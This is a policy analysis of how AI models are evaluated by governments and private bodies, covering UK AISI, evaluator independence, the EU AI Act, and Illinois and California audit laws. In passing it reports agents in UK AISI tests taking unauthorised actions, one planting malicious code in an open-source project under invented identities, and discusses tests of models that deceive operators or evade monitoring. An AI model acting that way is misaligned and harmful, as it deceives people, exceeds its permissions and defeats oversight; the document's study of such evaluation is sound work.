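#### Limits on shopping for a lenient evaluator

A company that can freely replace its evaluator may keep looking until one gives it a clean report. Suppose a model has a serious problem and each of three evaluators has an independent 30% chance of missing it. A company that hires one of them has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it hires all three confidentially and publishes only the most favourable result, the chance rises to about 66% (1 − 0.7³), even if every evaluator is honest.

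Developers could prevent this by announcing each evaluation before it starts and publicly explaining any that they cancel or keep private. They could also appoint evaluators for fixed terms, explain any early dismissal, and let the evaluator give its own account. These terms shouldn't be renewed indefinitely, because an evaluator that works with the same people for many years may grow too comfortable with them. Each new evaluator would need months to learn the company's systems, so it would make sense to replace them one at a time.

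## Dividing the work between private evaluators and government

Taxpayers fund government testing, so a public body doesn't need developers' fees or donors' goodwill. A government can also change the law to make developers cooperate. But leaving all the testing to governments has drawbacks. They hire slowly and have political interests of their own, and the UK government still relies on developers' consent to test new models.

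### What each side brings

Government's clearest advantage over private evaluators is its power to compel developers. A legislature can require them to hand over a model or delay its release, and courts can enforce the requirement. But a government agency doesn't automatically have these powers. UK AISI, for example, is part of the British government but tests models by voluntary agreement, as METR does.

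Governments also hold classified knowledge. Designing a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon might require secret data on engineered pathogens. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that some private staff can get security clearances, but private organisations struggle to do large-scale work with classified material and can't use the most sensitive material at all. UK AISI recruited some of its roughly 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

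Elected politicians can question a public body about its work, although this can be slow. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that his parliamentary committee had asked in July to meet UK AISI and heard nothing definite until September, when the institute proposed a date during a recess. Ministers can also keep a public body's work private. A parliamentarian asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. METR, by contrast, publishes a list of its evaluations.

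Private evaluators can often start work sooner than governments. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that governments tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money, while private organisations can take a risk on an unproven method and attract people with rare skills. But private evaluators are not accountable to voters, and most depend on developers for access or fees.

Private evaluators are also freer to publish findings that a government would dislike, though a government can still restrict their work. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid breaching the order. While the order lasted, it would have denied access to a British citizen working for a private evaluator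 in California as well as to a government tester in London.

### How UK AISI and US CAISI work

UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

Government evaluators sometimes get access to much more than a finished model. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, internal security information, and data from its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The researchers tried to get past early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic used their findings to improve them (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

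Government testing can also go wrong by exposing outsiders to the models being tested, even when it produces important findings. UK AISI reported cyber tests in the summer of 2026 in which it deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Ticong reports that Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them, and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unauthorised actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

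UK AISI runs its own tests and also supports private evaluators. It helps fund METR and publishes Inspect, a software tool that other organisations can use to build and run evaluations.

US CAISI is part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on national security risks, assess foreign models and protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. That September it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security.

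The finding may well be right, but a body tasked with defending American companies has a reason to reach it. METR has also evaluated DeepSeek's models, so readers have a second opinion on their capabilities from an organisation without that task. This is a good reason to have both kinds of evaluator, even when they run similar tests.

Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls UK AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Most of the leading developers are in the US, however, so UK AISI needs the cooperation of US companies and, in practice, of the US government.

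### Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences that it offered only to approved US organisations. It did not let UK AISI test the model first. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The Financial Times, which broke the story, said that comparable US organisations had received access and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

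It isn't clear who made this decision, though press reports described it as Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

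Anthropic may therefore have been following US policy when it withheld Mythos 5.1, but it has not publicly said so. The policy evidently allowed some British testing. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though that model was also restricted to selected US organisations, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, according to a government spokesperson quoted in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

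In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, Ticong reports. UK AISI had recently observed Mythos 5 misbehaving and was well placed to check the reported improvement, but it had no chance to do so before the launch. The generally available Claude Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model, but it would have been a poor substitute because it blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos 5.1 allows.

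The dispute eased within weeks. On 12 October Narayan announced that Britain would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models, which NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described as a reversal by the US. UK AISI was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that Narayan did not name all the models, so outsiders could not tell whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

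A minister told Parliament that UK AISI had early access to models because developers respected it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Respect may be enough while developers are free to choose whether to grant access, but it gives the institute no right to access a model if the developer or the developer's government objects.

A British law would solve only part of this problem. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek. Parliament could ban companies from selling untested models in the UK. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in the UK, so such a ban would have given the company little reason to submit the model for testing. The US government has far more direct power over American developers.

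A private evaluator in the developer's home country may have better access to a model than an allied government does. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on 22 September, whereas the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic to keep that model and others from UK AISI.

### Matching the test to the tester

Governments and private evaluators can each take different tests. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 paper by Merlin Stein and colleagues, compared nine auditing regimes in other industries. Public bodies, or private ones they appointed, tended to do more of the work where the risks were high and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues recommended that governments take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need grey-box or white-box access. They thought private firms under public oversight could more efficiently run black-box tests and audit companies' governance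 and security.

They also estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to do its share, which is more than UK AISI has. If a government can't recruit that many specialists, it may have to give private evaluators some of the sensitive work or leave it undone.

Thurnherr and colleagues adapted this approach to ask who should develop a test, which isn't always the organisation that runs it. The developer could be a government institute, an institute working with contractors, a third party with a grant, or an AI company. They suggest first finding out which of these could develop the test, then choosing among them by speed, independence and whether a government could detect a badly made test.

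Thurnherr and colleagues refer to nine criteria in their memo, but their numbered list contains eight. The table applies those eight to two tests, one of whether a model could give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon and one of whether it would deceive its operators. Thurnherr and colleagues worked through a version of the biological test themselves, but not a test for deception.

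| Criterion | Instructions for an advanced biological weapon | Deception of operators |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Rare, but government weapons experts have it | Rare, and mostly in AI companies, UK AISI and a few private evaluators |
| Sensitive information | May need classified data | Needs little classified data, but may need a developer's secrets |
| Urgency | High if models may soon give such help and no good test exists | High, because agents have already deceived people in real use |
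| Incentives | Most of the harm would fall on the public, so accountability is important | The public could also suffer, though developers need to trust the models they use internally |
| Access to the model | Extensive, including its internals | Chain of thought at least, and preferably internals and training records |
| Cost | High, because of expert staff and security | High, because of realistic simulations and long transcripts |
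| Skill with the method | Bringing out abilities that the model hides or refuses to use | Building situations that the model doesn't recognise as tests |
| Ease of checking | Hard for anyone without clearance | Others can repeat the test but may disagree about what it means |

Thurnherr and colleagues concluded that a government institute should develop the biological test in-house, largely because it requires classified data. Another test would measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon by explaining unclassified information. An evaluator could compare how well people do a related task with and without the model, which requires biologists but probably no classified data. Thurnherr and colleagues recommended that governments fund several third parties to develop such tests, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others could verify.

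The case for private evaluators is stronger for deception, because they have much of the expertise and can publish their methods for others to criticise. Apollo Research describes an early experiment in which it let a model reason in a private scratchpad. It wondered whether the scratchpad itself was prompting the model to play a deceiver, so it also ran the experiment without one. After it published the work, criticism from other researchers led it to run a further variation and improve its analysis. A government could publish research like this too, as UK AISI does, but it couldn't invite such wide criticism of a test built on classified data.

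Publishing every detail of a test would help developers train their models to pass it. An evaluator could publish its method and some scenarios while keeping the rest private, and a government institute could repeat the test with its own scenarios. Thurnherr and colleagues note that deception is hard to assess without examining a model's inner workings. If a developer won't grant that access, the government may need to negotiate for it or require it, even if a private evaluator then does the evaluation.

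### Three ways to organise testing

#### Government tests directly

UK AISI is the main example of a government body that does its own testing. A government that does this controls the method, can protect classified data and doesn't need to hire someone with a commercial interest in the result. It also learns enough about the technology to judge what private evaluators tell it.

This approach is expensive, and it does little to develop other evaluators. If a country relies on one institute, a budget cut or a change of government could end most of its testing. An institute that finds a problem may also hesitate to publish it because of a trade negotiation or an alliance, considerations that would not normally affect a nonprofit.

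#### Government sets the methods and private bodies test

A government could decide what evaluators must measure and accredit organisations to measure it. Apollo asked NIST to standardise terms such as "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "benchmarking". Common definitions would make it easier to compare two evaluators' reports, or to notice that a company had described a brief search for faults as an audit.

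Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could negotiate access to models on evaluators' behalf, so that a small organisation doesn't have to bargain alone with a large developer. They also suggest that governments could temporarily take on some of the evaluators' legal liability, and could require developers to register their internal safety tests in advance, which would make it harder to drop a test after seeing the result.

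The main difficulty is that official methods may quickly become outdated. METR has struggled to keep its tests up to date with the models, even though it can change them whenever it likes. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that very specific guidance could discourage evaluators from experimenting. A government would do better to specify the question and the quality of evidence it expects, and let evaluators choose and revise their tests.

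#### Government licenses competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", which would give private bodies a larger role. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of some risk. It would license private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulators would write detailed rules, check that their clients followed them, and compete to find cheaper or more effective ways to achieve the government's outcomes. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

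Private regulators are attractive because they could pay for scarce specialists and change their methods without waiting for new legislation. They would also have more power than METR or Apollo has now, because a company would have to remain under a licensed regulator to operate.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, has proposed a voluntary version. Developers that chose to be certified by a government-authorised private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. This would be easier to introduce because it offers developers a benefit instead of imposing a duty, but a developer that expected to fail could stay out. Because the protection concerns misuse by customers, it would also do little to encourage better control of agents inside a company. California's new laws on verification organisations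 also use licensed private bodies.

#### Would developers choose lenient regulators?

One objection is that developers would choose the least demanding regulator. Regulators would then have to relax their rules to keep clients, even if most would rather be strict. Something similar happened in the Gujarat pollution audits.

Supporters of regulatory markets can reply that a lenient private regulator would risk its licence, and with it all its clients, whereas an ordinary auditor caught favouring one client may lose only that client. The government could also check some of the regulator's work, and could penalise developers that knowingly chose a careless regulator.

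This answer works only if the government can recognise leniency and is willing to act. When disasters are rare, outcomes alone would be a poor guide to leniency. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 1% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has about a 99% chance of a clean record (0.999¹⁰), but the lenient one still has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰). The government would need evidence it could get before a disaster. For example, it could give each regulator a model with a known hidden fault and see whether the regulator found it, though it would still need skilled testers of its own to do that.

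Another problem is that a handful of frontier developers could probably support only two or three specialised regulators. If the government closed one, its clients would have to move to a competitor that might not have enough staff, so officials might tolerate poor work to avoid the disruption. Assigning regulators to developers would remove the incentive to please clients, but it would also remove much of the competition that makes the proposal attractive. As a compromise, regulators could compete for government appointments, with officials judging the quality of their work and developers paying through a common levy.

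For now, combining direct government testing with publicly supported private evaluation seems safer than a licensed market. It would let governments build the expertise needed to supervise private regulators, and they could still move to licensing later.

### Evaluators' advice to governments

Private evaluators also influence governments before any test takes place by advising them on what to measure and what rules to write. Apollo showed some of its work on deception at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Soon afterwards, it advised NIST that an evaluator should define how a behaviour could cause harm, build varied scenarios that share only that behaviour, repeat the test with different wording, and look for other explanations of the result.

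Apollo told NIST that it might make sense for evaluators to inform a government agency or AI safety institute of notable findings by default. If publishing a finding might help someone misuse a model, the evaluator could plan publication with the agency. Sharing findings this way would be useful, but the evaluator's contract with the developer would have to allow it. Apollo also recommended that an agency collect data on whether evaluations prevent harm. A government is better placed to do this than any single evaluator because it could compare incidents across companies.

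It also recommended that NIST align American and international standards for who tests advanced models and how. An evaluator that works in several countries would then face fewer conflicting requirements, and a small institute could more easily use another country's results.

Besides advising the European AI Office, METR testified to the US Senate in September 2026. Testimony lets an evaluator explain its findings directly to lawmakers, but confidentiality terms may limit its answers. Under the terms OpenAI published in 2025, for instance, an evaluator might be able to testify more fully if subpoenaed than if invited.

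Governments need this advice because few officials have tested a frontier model themselves. But evaluators have an interest in what governments decide. Apollo, for example, was advising NIST on standards for the kind of work it does. The memo by Thurnherr and colleagues, which recommends public grants and accreditation for third parties, has 15 authors, including people who worked at Apollo, SecureBio and UK AISI. Their experience probably made the memo better, and the memo discloses their affiliations. Officials should still consult people who wouldn't gain work from the recommendations, including security specialists and auditors from other industries, before they write evaluators' preferred methods into law.

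## Laws and official agreements that give evaluators a role

Most outside assessments of frontier developers have been voluntary, but a few laws now give evaluators a firmer role. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can have experts evaluate a model without the developer's consent. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California has chosen to regulate AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Its earlier AI safety law and New York's only require developers to disclose whether outsiders took part in assessments.

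### The EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find faults. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 55, which contains these duties, lets developers do all the testing themselves. The Act's introductory recitals mention independent external testing "as appropriate", but they don't create a separate duty.

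Article 92 lets the Commission, through its AI Office, carry out its own evaluation to check whether a developer is complying, if the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. Before any such evaluation, it must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

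The Commission can appoint experts from the scientific panel or elsewhere to do the evaluation on its behalf. They must have expertise in AI, be independent of any AI provider, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Existing evaluators could find the independence condition difficult to meet, because Apollo Research charges developers fees and METR uses free computing credits from developers.

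The Commission can request access to the model through an API (the interface that programmers use) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover the model's internals. The request must state its legal basis, the reasons for it, a deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

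The findings go to the Commission. The Act protects trade secrets and gives the appointed experts no right to publish. But unlike a private evaluator, the Commission can act on the findings. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses access can be fined even if its model turns out to be safe.

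The main weakness of Article 92 is that the Commission decides whether to use it, so a developer could go for years without an evaluation. The Act also focuses on models that companies place on the EU market, so it probably doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Outside evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice makes outside evaluation a more regular part of releasing a model. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

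Under the safety chapter, a signatory must assess at least four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it promises to have qualified independent evaluators, whom it chooses, test the model in addition to its own staff.

To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they receive. The developer has to give them adequate access, information, time and other resources, and promises not to store or analyse their test inputs or the model's answers without permission. Apollo had feared that developers would tune later models to the tests, and this promise should make that harder.

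#### The two exceptions

A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full risk assessment. It must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and that no known difference between the two is likely to increase the risk. This is sensible for small updates, since there are few qualified evaluators and they are better used on models that might be more dangerous. But the developer makes the comparison, and benchmark scores can be unreliable. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, were inconclusive, and a developer might have been able to defend very different conclusions about whether that model was more capable than the last one.

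The other exception applies if the developer looks early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. For example, the Code treats a public call open for 20 business days as an adequate search. A developer that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This exception could become a loophole. A developer that offered evaluators little time and required strict confidentiality might receive no suitable applications, then release the model without outside tests. The AI Office could object, because the developer has to explain why it relied on the exception in the Model Report it submits for each model. To object effectively, officials would need to check the terms the developer offered as well as whether it advertised.

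#### Who sees the results

The Model Report includes any available reports from outside evaluators and explains why the developer chose those evaluators. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code gives evaluators more freedom after release. A signatory promises a suitable number of them free access to the most capable version it has released and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' chains of thought where these exist. If the evaluators follow the developer's disclosure procedure, the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk.

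These terms are much better for evaluators than those in the 2025 contracts in which OpenAI required written approval before publication. But they apply after the developer has decided to release the model, and they are also subject to the similarly-safe-or-safer exception.

#### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. By late November it did not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation, the appointment of experts to conduct one, or a fine. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because the AI Office can ask for documents or talk to a developer without announcing it. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

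Practice still seems to fall short of the Code. SecureBio and METR had no more than half the recommended time to test GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 respectively, both of which were released in September. Neither case proves a breach, because the developers may have relied on other evaluators to meet their commitments. The AI Office should be able to tell from the Model Reports whether the developers complied, but the public can't.

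### Illinois's annual audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, through the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The bill passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to five, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed it.

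The audit requirement applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations (ten times the EU's threshold) to train a model and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Each company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

#### What the auditor checks

The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act. This section requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading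 control.

Section 10 also requires the company to produce a transparency report with each new model and to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework.

The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. Suppose a company commits in its framework to checking whether each new model can evade the company's monitoring. The auditor could confirm that the company ran the tests, recorded the results and added the safeguards that the framework prescribed. But the Act doesn't clearly require the auditor to assess whether the tests were good enough to catch a model that was hiding its ability. METR considered such questions in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports,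 and its answers were often the most useful part of those reviews.

The audit's value will therefore depend heavily on what companies put in their frameworks. Each framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but the Act sets no minimum amount of outside testing. A company could apparently write that it will use outside evaluators when it sees a need. But if it promises an outside evaluation before every major release, the auditor can check whether it kept the promise, and the state can penalise it if it didn't. This makes voluntary commitments much stronger, but may also encourage cautious lawyers to remove them. The company would have to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

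#### Independence and access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat's pollution audits. As safeguards, the Act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, bars fees that depend on the result, and requires the auditor to have experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety. The auditor's report must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

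The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer presumably counts, but it's less clear whether a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would. The state could usefully settle this before companies choose their first auditors.

Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Act. The company can make them read the material on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality. The Act doesn't mention running or retraining a model, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a test might have to argue that access to the model was necessary to check compliance.

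Employees may hesitate to help the auditor. The whistleblower section protects staff who handle safety incidents when they report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, an employee might reasonably want clearer protection before telling an auditor which records to request.

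#### The report and the penalties

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

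The state can request access to the report, but the Act again provides for access "with redactions", so officials have no clear right under this provision to read the whole report. Another provision exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. A firm right to the full text would have been better, because the state could then check whether a company had cut anything important, without exposing the company's secrets to competitors.

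The Act makes audits compulsory but gives auditors no right to publish their own account or to dispute a redaction publicly. METR has both rights under its voluntary embedded arrangement with Anthropic.

The Illinois General Assembly capped the civil penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can be penalized for not having an audit or for breaking its own framework, but only the attorney general can bring the case. A bad audit report carries no automatic penalty, and the Act doesn't let the auditor or the state stop a release because of one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of its annual revenue of just over $500 million. The amount is trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic, which would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a published violation.

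The public may also not see the first reports until late 2028 or even 2029. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so an auditor who started work in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

### California's laws on auditors

#### SB 813

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official status for evaluators, called "independent verification organisation". By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set out how an AI auditor can apply for this status, what it must demonstrate, and when the agency may suspend or remove it.

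GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which requires the agency to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, and manages its conflicts of interest. The organisation may accept a reasonable market fee from the company it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. It can't rely on that company operationally or let the company control its conclusions.

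The law does not require developers to use such an organisation or undergo an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. A designated organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company.

Earlier drafts would have done more. Under one version, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This is close to the bargain Dean Ball proposed. Another draft would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety.

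Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome. Without this change, a lenient certificate could have made it much harder for injured people to win compensation. But the change also removes the main reason for a developer to seek certification. A company might still want an audit from a designated organisation to reassure customers, insurers or a court, but the law gives it little other reason to get one.

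#### AB 1405

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer was following the framework required by California law would probably count. A test of whether a new model can write attack code probably would not, so METR could apparently continue its usual pre-release evaluations without registering.

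The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. A registered auditor can't take a job if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though it can accept an ordinary audit fee. Because the rule explicitly covers business relationships, it is much easier to apply to a partnership like Accenture's. An auditor also can't assess its own work. For example, if Goodfire helped OpenAI correct a model's behaviour during training, it couldn't later conduct a covered audit of that work.

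Individuals can't seek or negotiate a job with the company while auditing it. They also can't audit matters for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the enacted law has no such ban. Auditors can therefore apply to the company as soon as the audit ends, which leaves them some incentive to please it.

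The auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report has to describe the audit's limitations, including any matters within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access. This requirement is valuable because such gaps often determine how far a favourable result can be trusted. However, outsiders will benefit only if the company shares the report or another law requires it to.

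Auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years. The state can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer violations to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their profession's own rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This could help large accounting firms enter the market quickly. These firms know how to examine internal controls, but would need other specialists to judge whether a test for deception was sound.

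### Disclosure in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, don't require outside assessment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely follows their definitions, thresholds and structure, with additions that include a mandatory audit. All three laws require safety frameworks, transparency reports and reports of serious incidents.

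SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

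Disclosure still helps evaluators somewhat. A company that used METR for previous models would have to reveal if it used no outside evaluator for the next one, and journalists or customers could ask why. But a brief statement that outsiders "took part" could describe anything from a month of testing with access to full chains of thought to a single interview. The public would learn more if the laws also required developers to state how long evaluators had for testing, what access they received and whether they could publish freely.

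The attorneys general of California, Illinois and New York enforce the main duties in their states. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits. California has no similar bar and lets certain employees sue over retaliation. Neither state enforcement nor a retaliation suit would give an evaluator a right to enter the company.

### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

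No federal law requires frontier developers to undergo an outside audit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, comes closest to a national commitment. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. NDTV Profit describes the Accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

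The Accord promises independent external auditors or evaluators, but it doesn't secure the terms they most often have to bargain for, such as deep access to models and freedom to publish. Critics can still cite the promise if a signatory uses no outside assessor. The promise may also have had some influence on OpenAI's embedded assessments, though Sam Altman had promised those before the signing.

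A signatory that wrote the promise into its Illinois framework could be penalised under state law for breaking it. The Accord couldn't replace the Illinois audit, however, because it is voluntary and so doesn't require audits. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute only if the federal measure requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

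The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft of a federal law from June, might give evaluators a role through its part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. According to DLA Piper (2026), the federal government would license and oversee private verification organisations, and large frontier developers would have to hire them for audits. This would combine the official credential in California's SB 813 with the compulsory audit in Illinois's SB 315, and it resembles the system of licensed private regulators that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed.

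Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act, a separate federal bill, creates any duties unless Congress passes it. Crowell & Moring thought federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term, and said the three state laws had in effect created a national standard. However, only Illinois's law sets that standard for outside audits. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether a system of verification organisations would be feasible.

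### A developer in Illinois, California and the EU

Suppose a Californian company had revenue of $20 billion in 2027. In June 2028 it releases a major new model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, in the US and the EU. It has signed the EU Code, and its staff use a stronger model that it doesn't plan to release.

In Illinois the company must hire an auditor during 2028. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, including the parts on internal use, but doesn't have to test either model.

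California does not require the developer to get an outside assessment. The developer must publish its framework and disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing the new model. It could volunteer for an audit by a designated verification organisation, if the state has designated any by then. From 2029, the firm that does the developer's Illinois audit will have to join California's registry if it also checks whether the developer's internal controls comply with California law.

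Under the EU Code, the company needs outside evaluators to test the new model for all four named risks, because it can't plausibly call a major advance "similarly safe or safer" than its predecessor. It might need two or three organisations, since an expert in biological weapons may know little about loss of control. It could probably skip outside evaluation for a minor update released in October.

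The company must therefore have one compliance audit by law and outside tests for four risks under a code it chose to sign. If it hadn't signed, it would have to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties, possibly without outside tests. The Commission could also order its own evaluation at any time if it had grounds.

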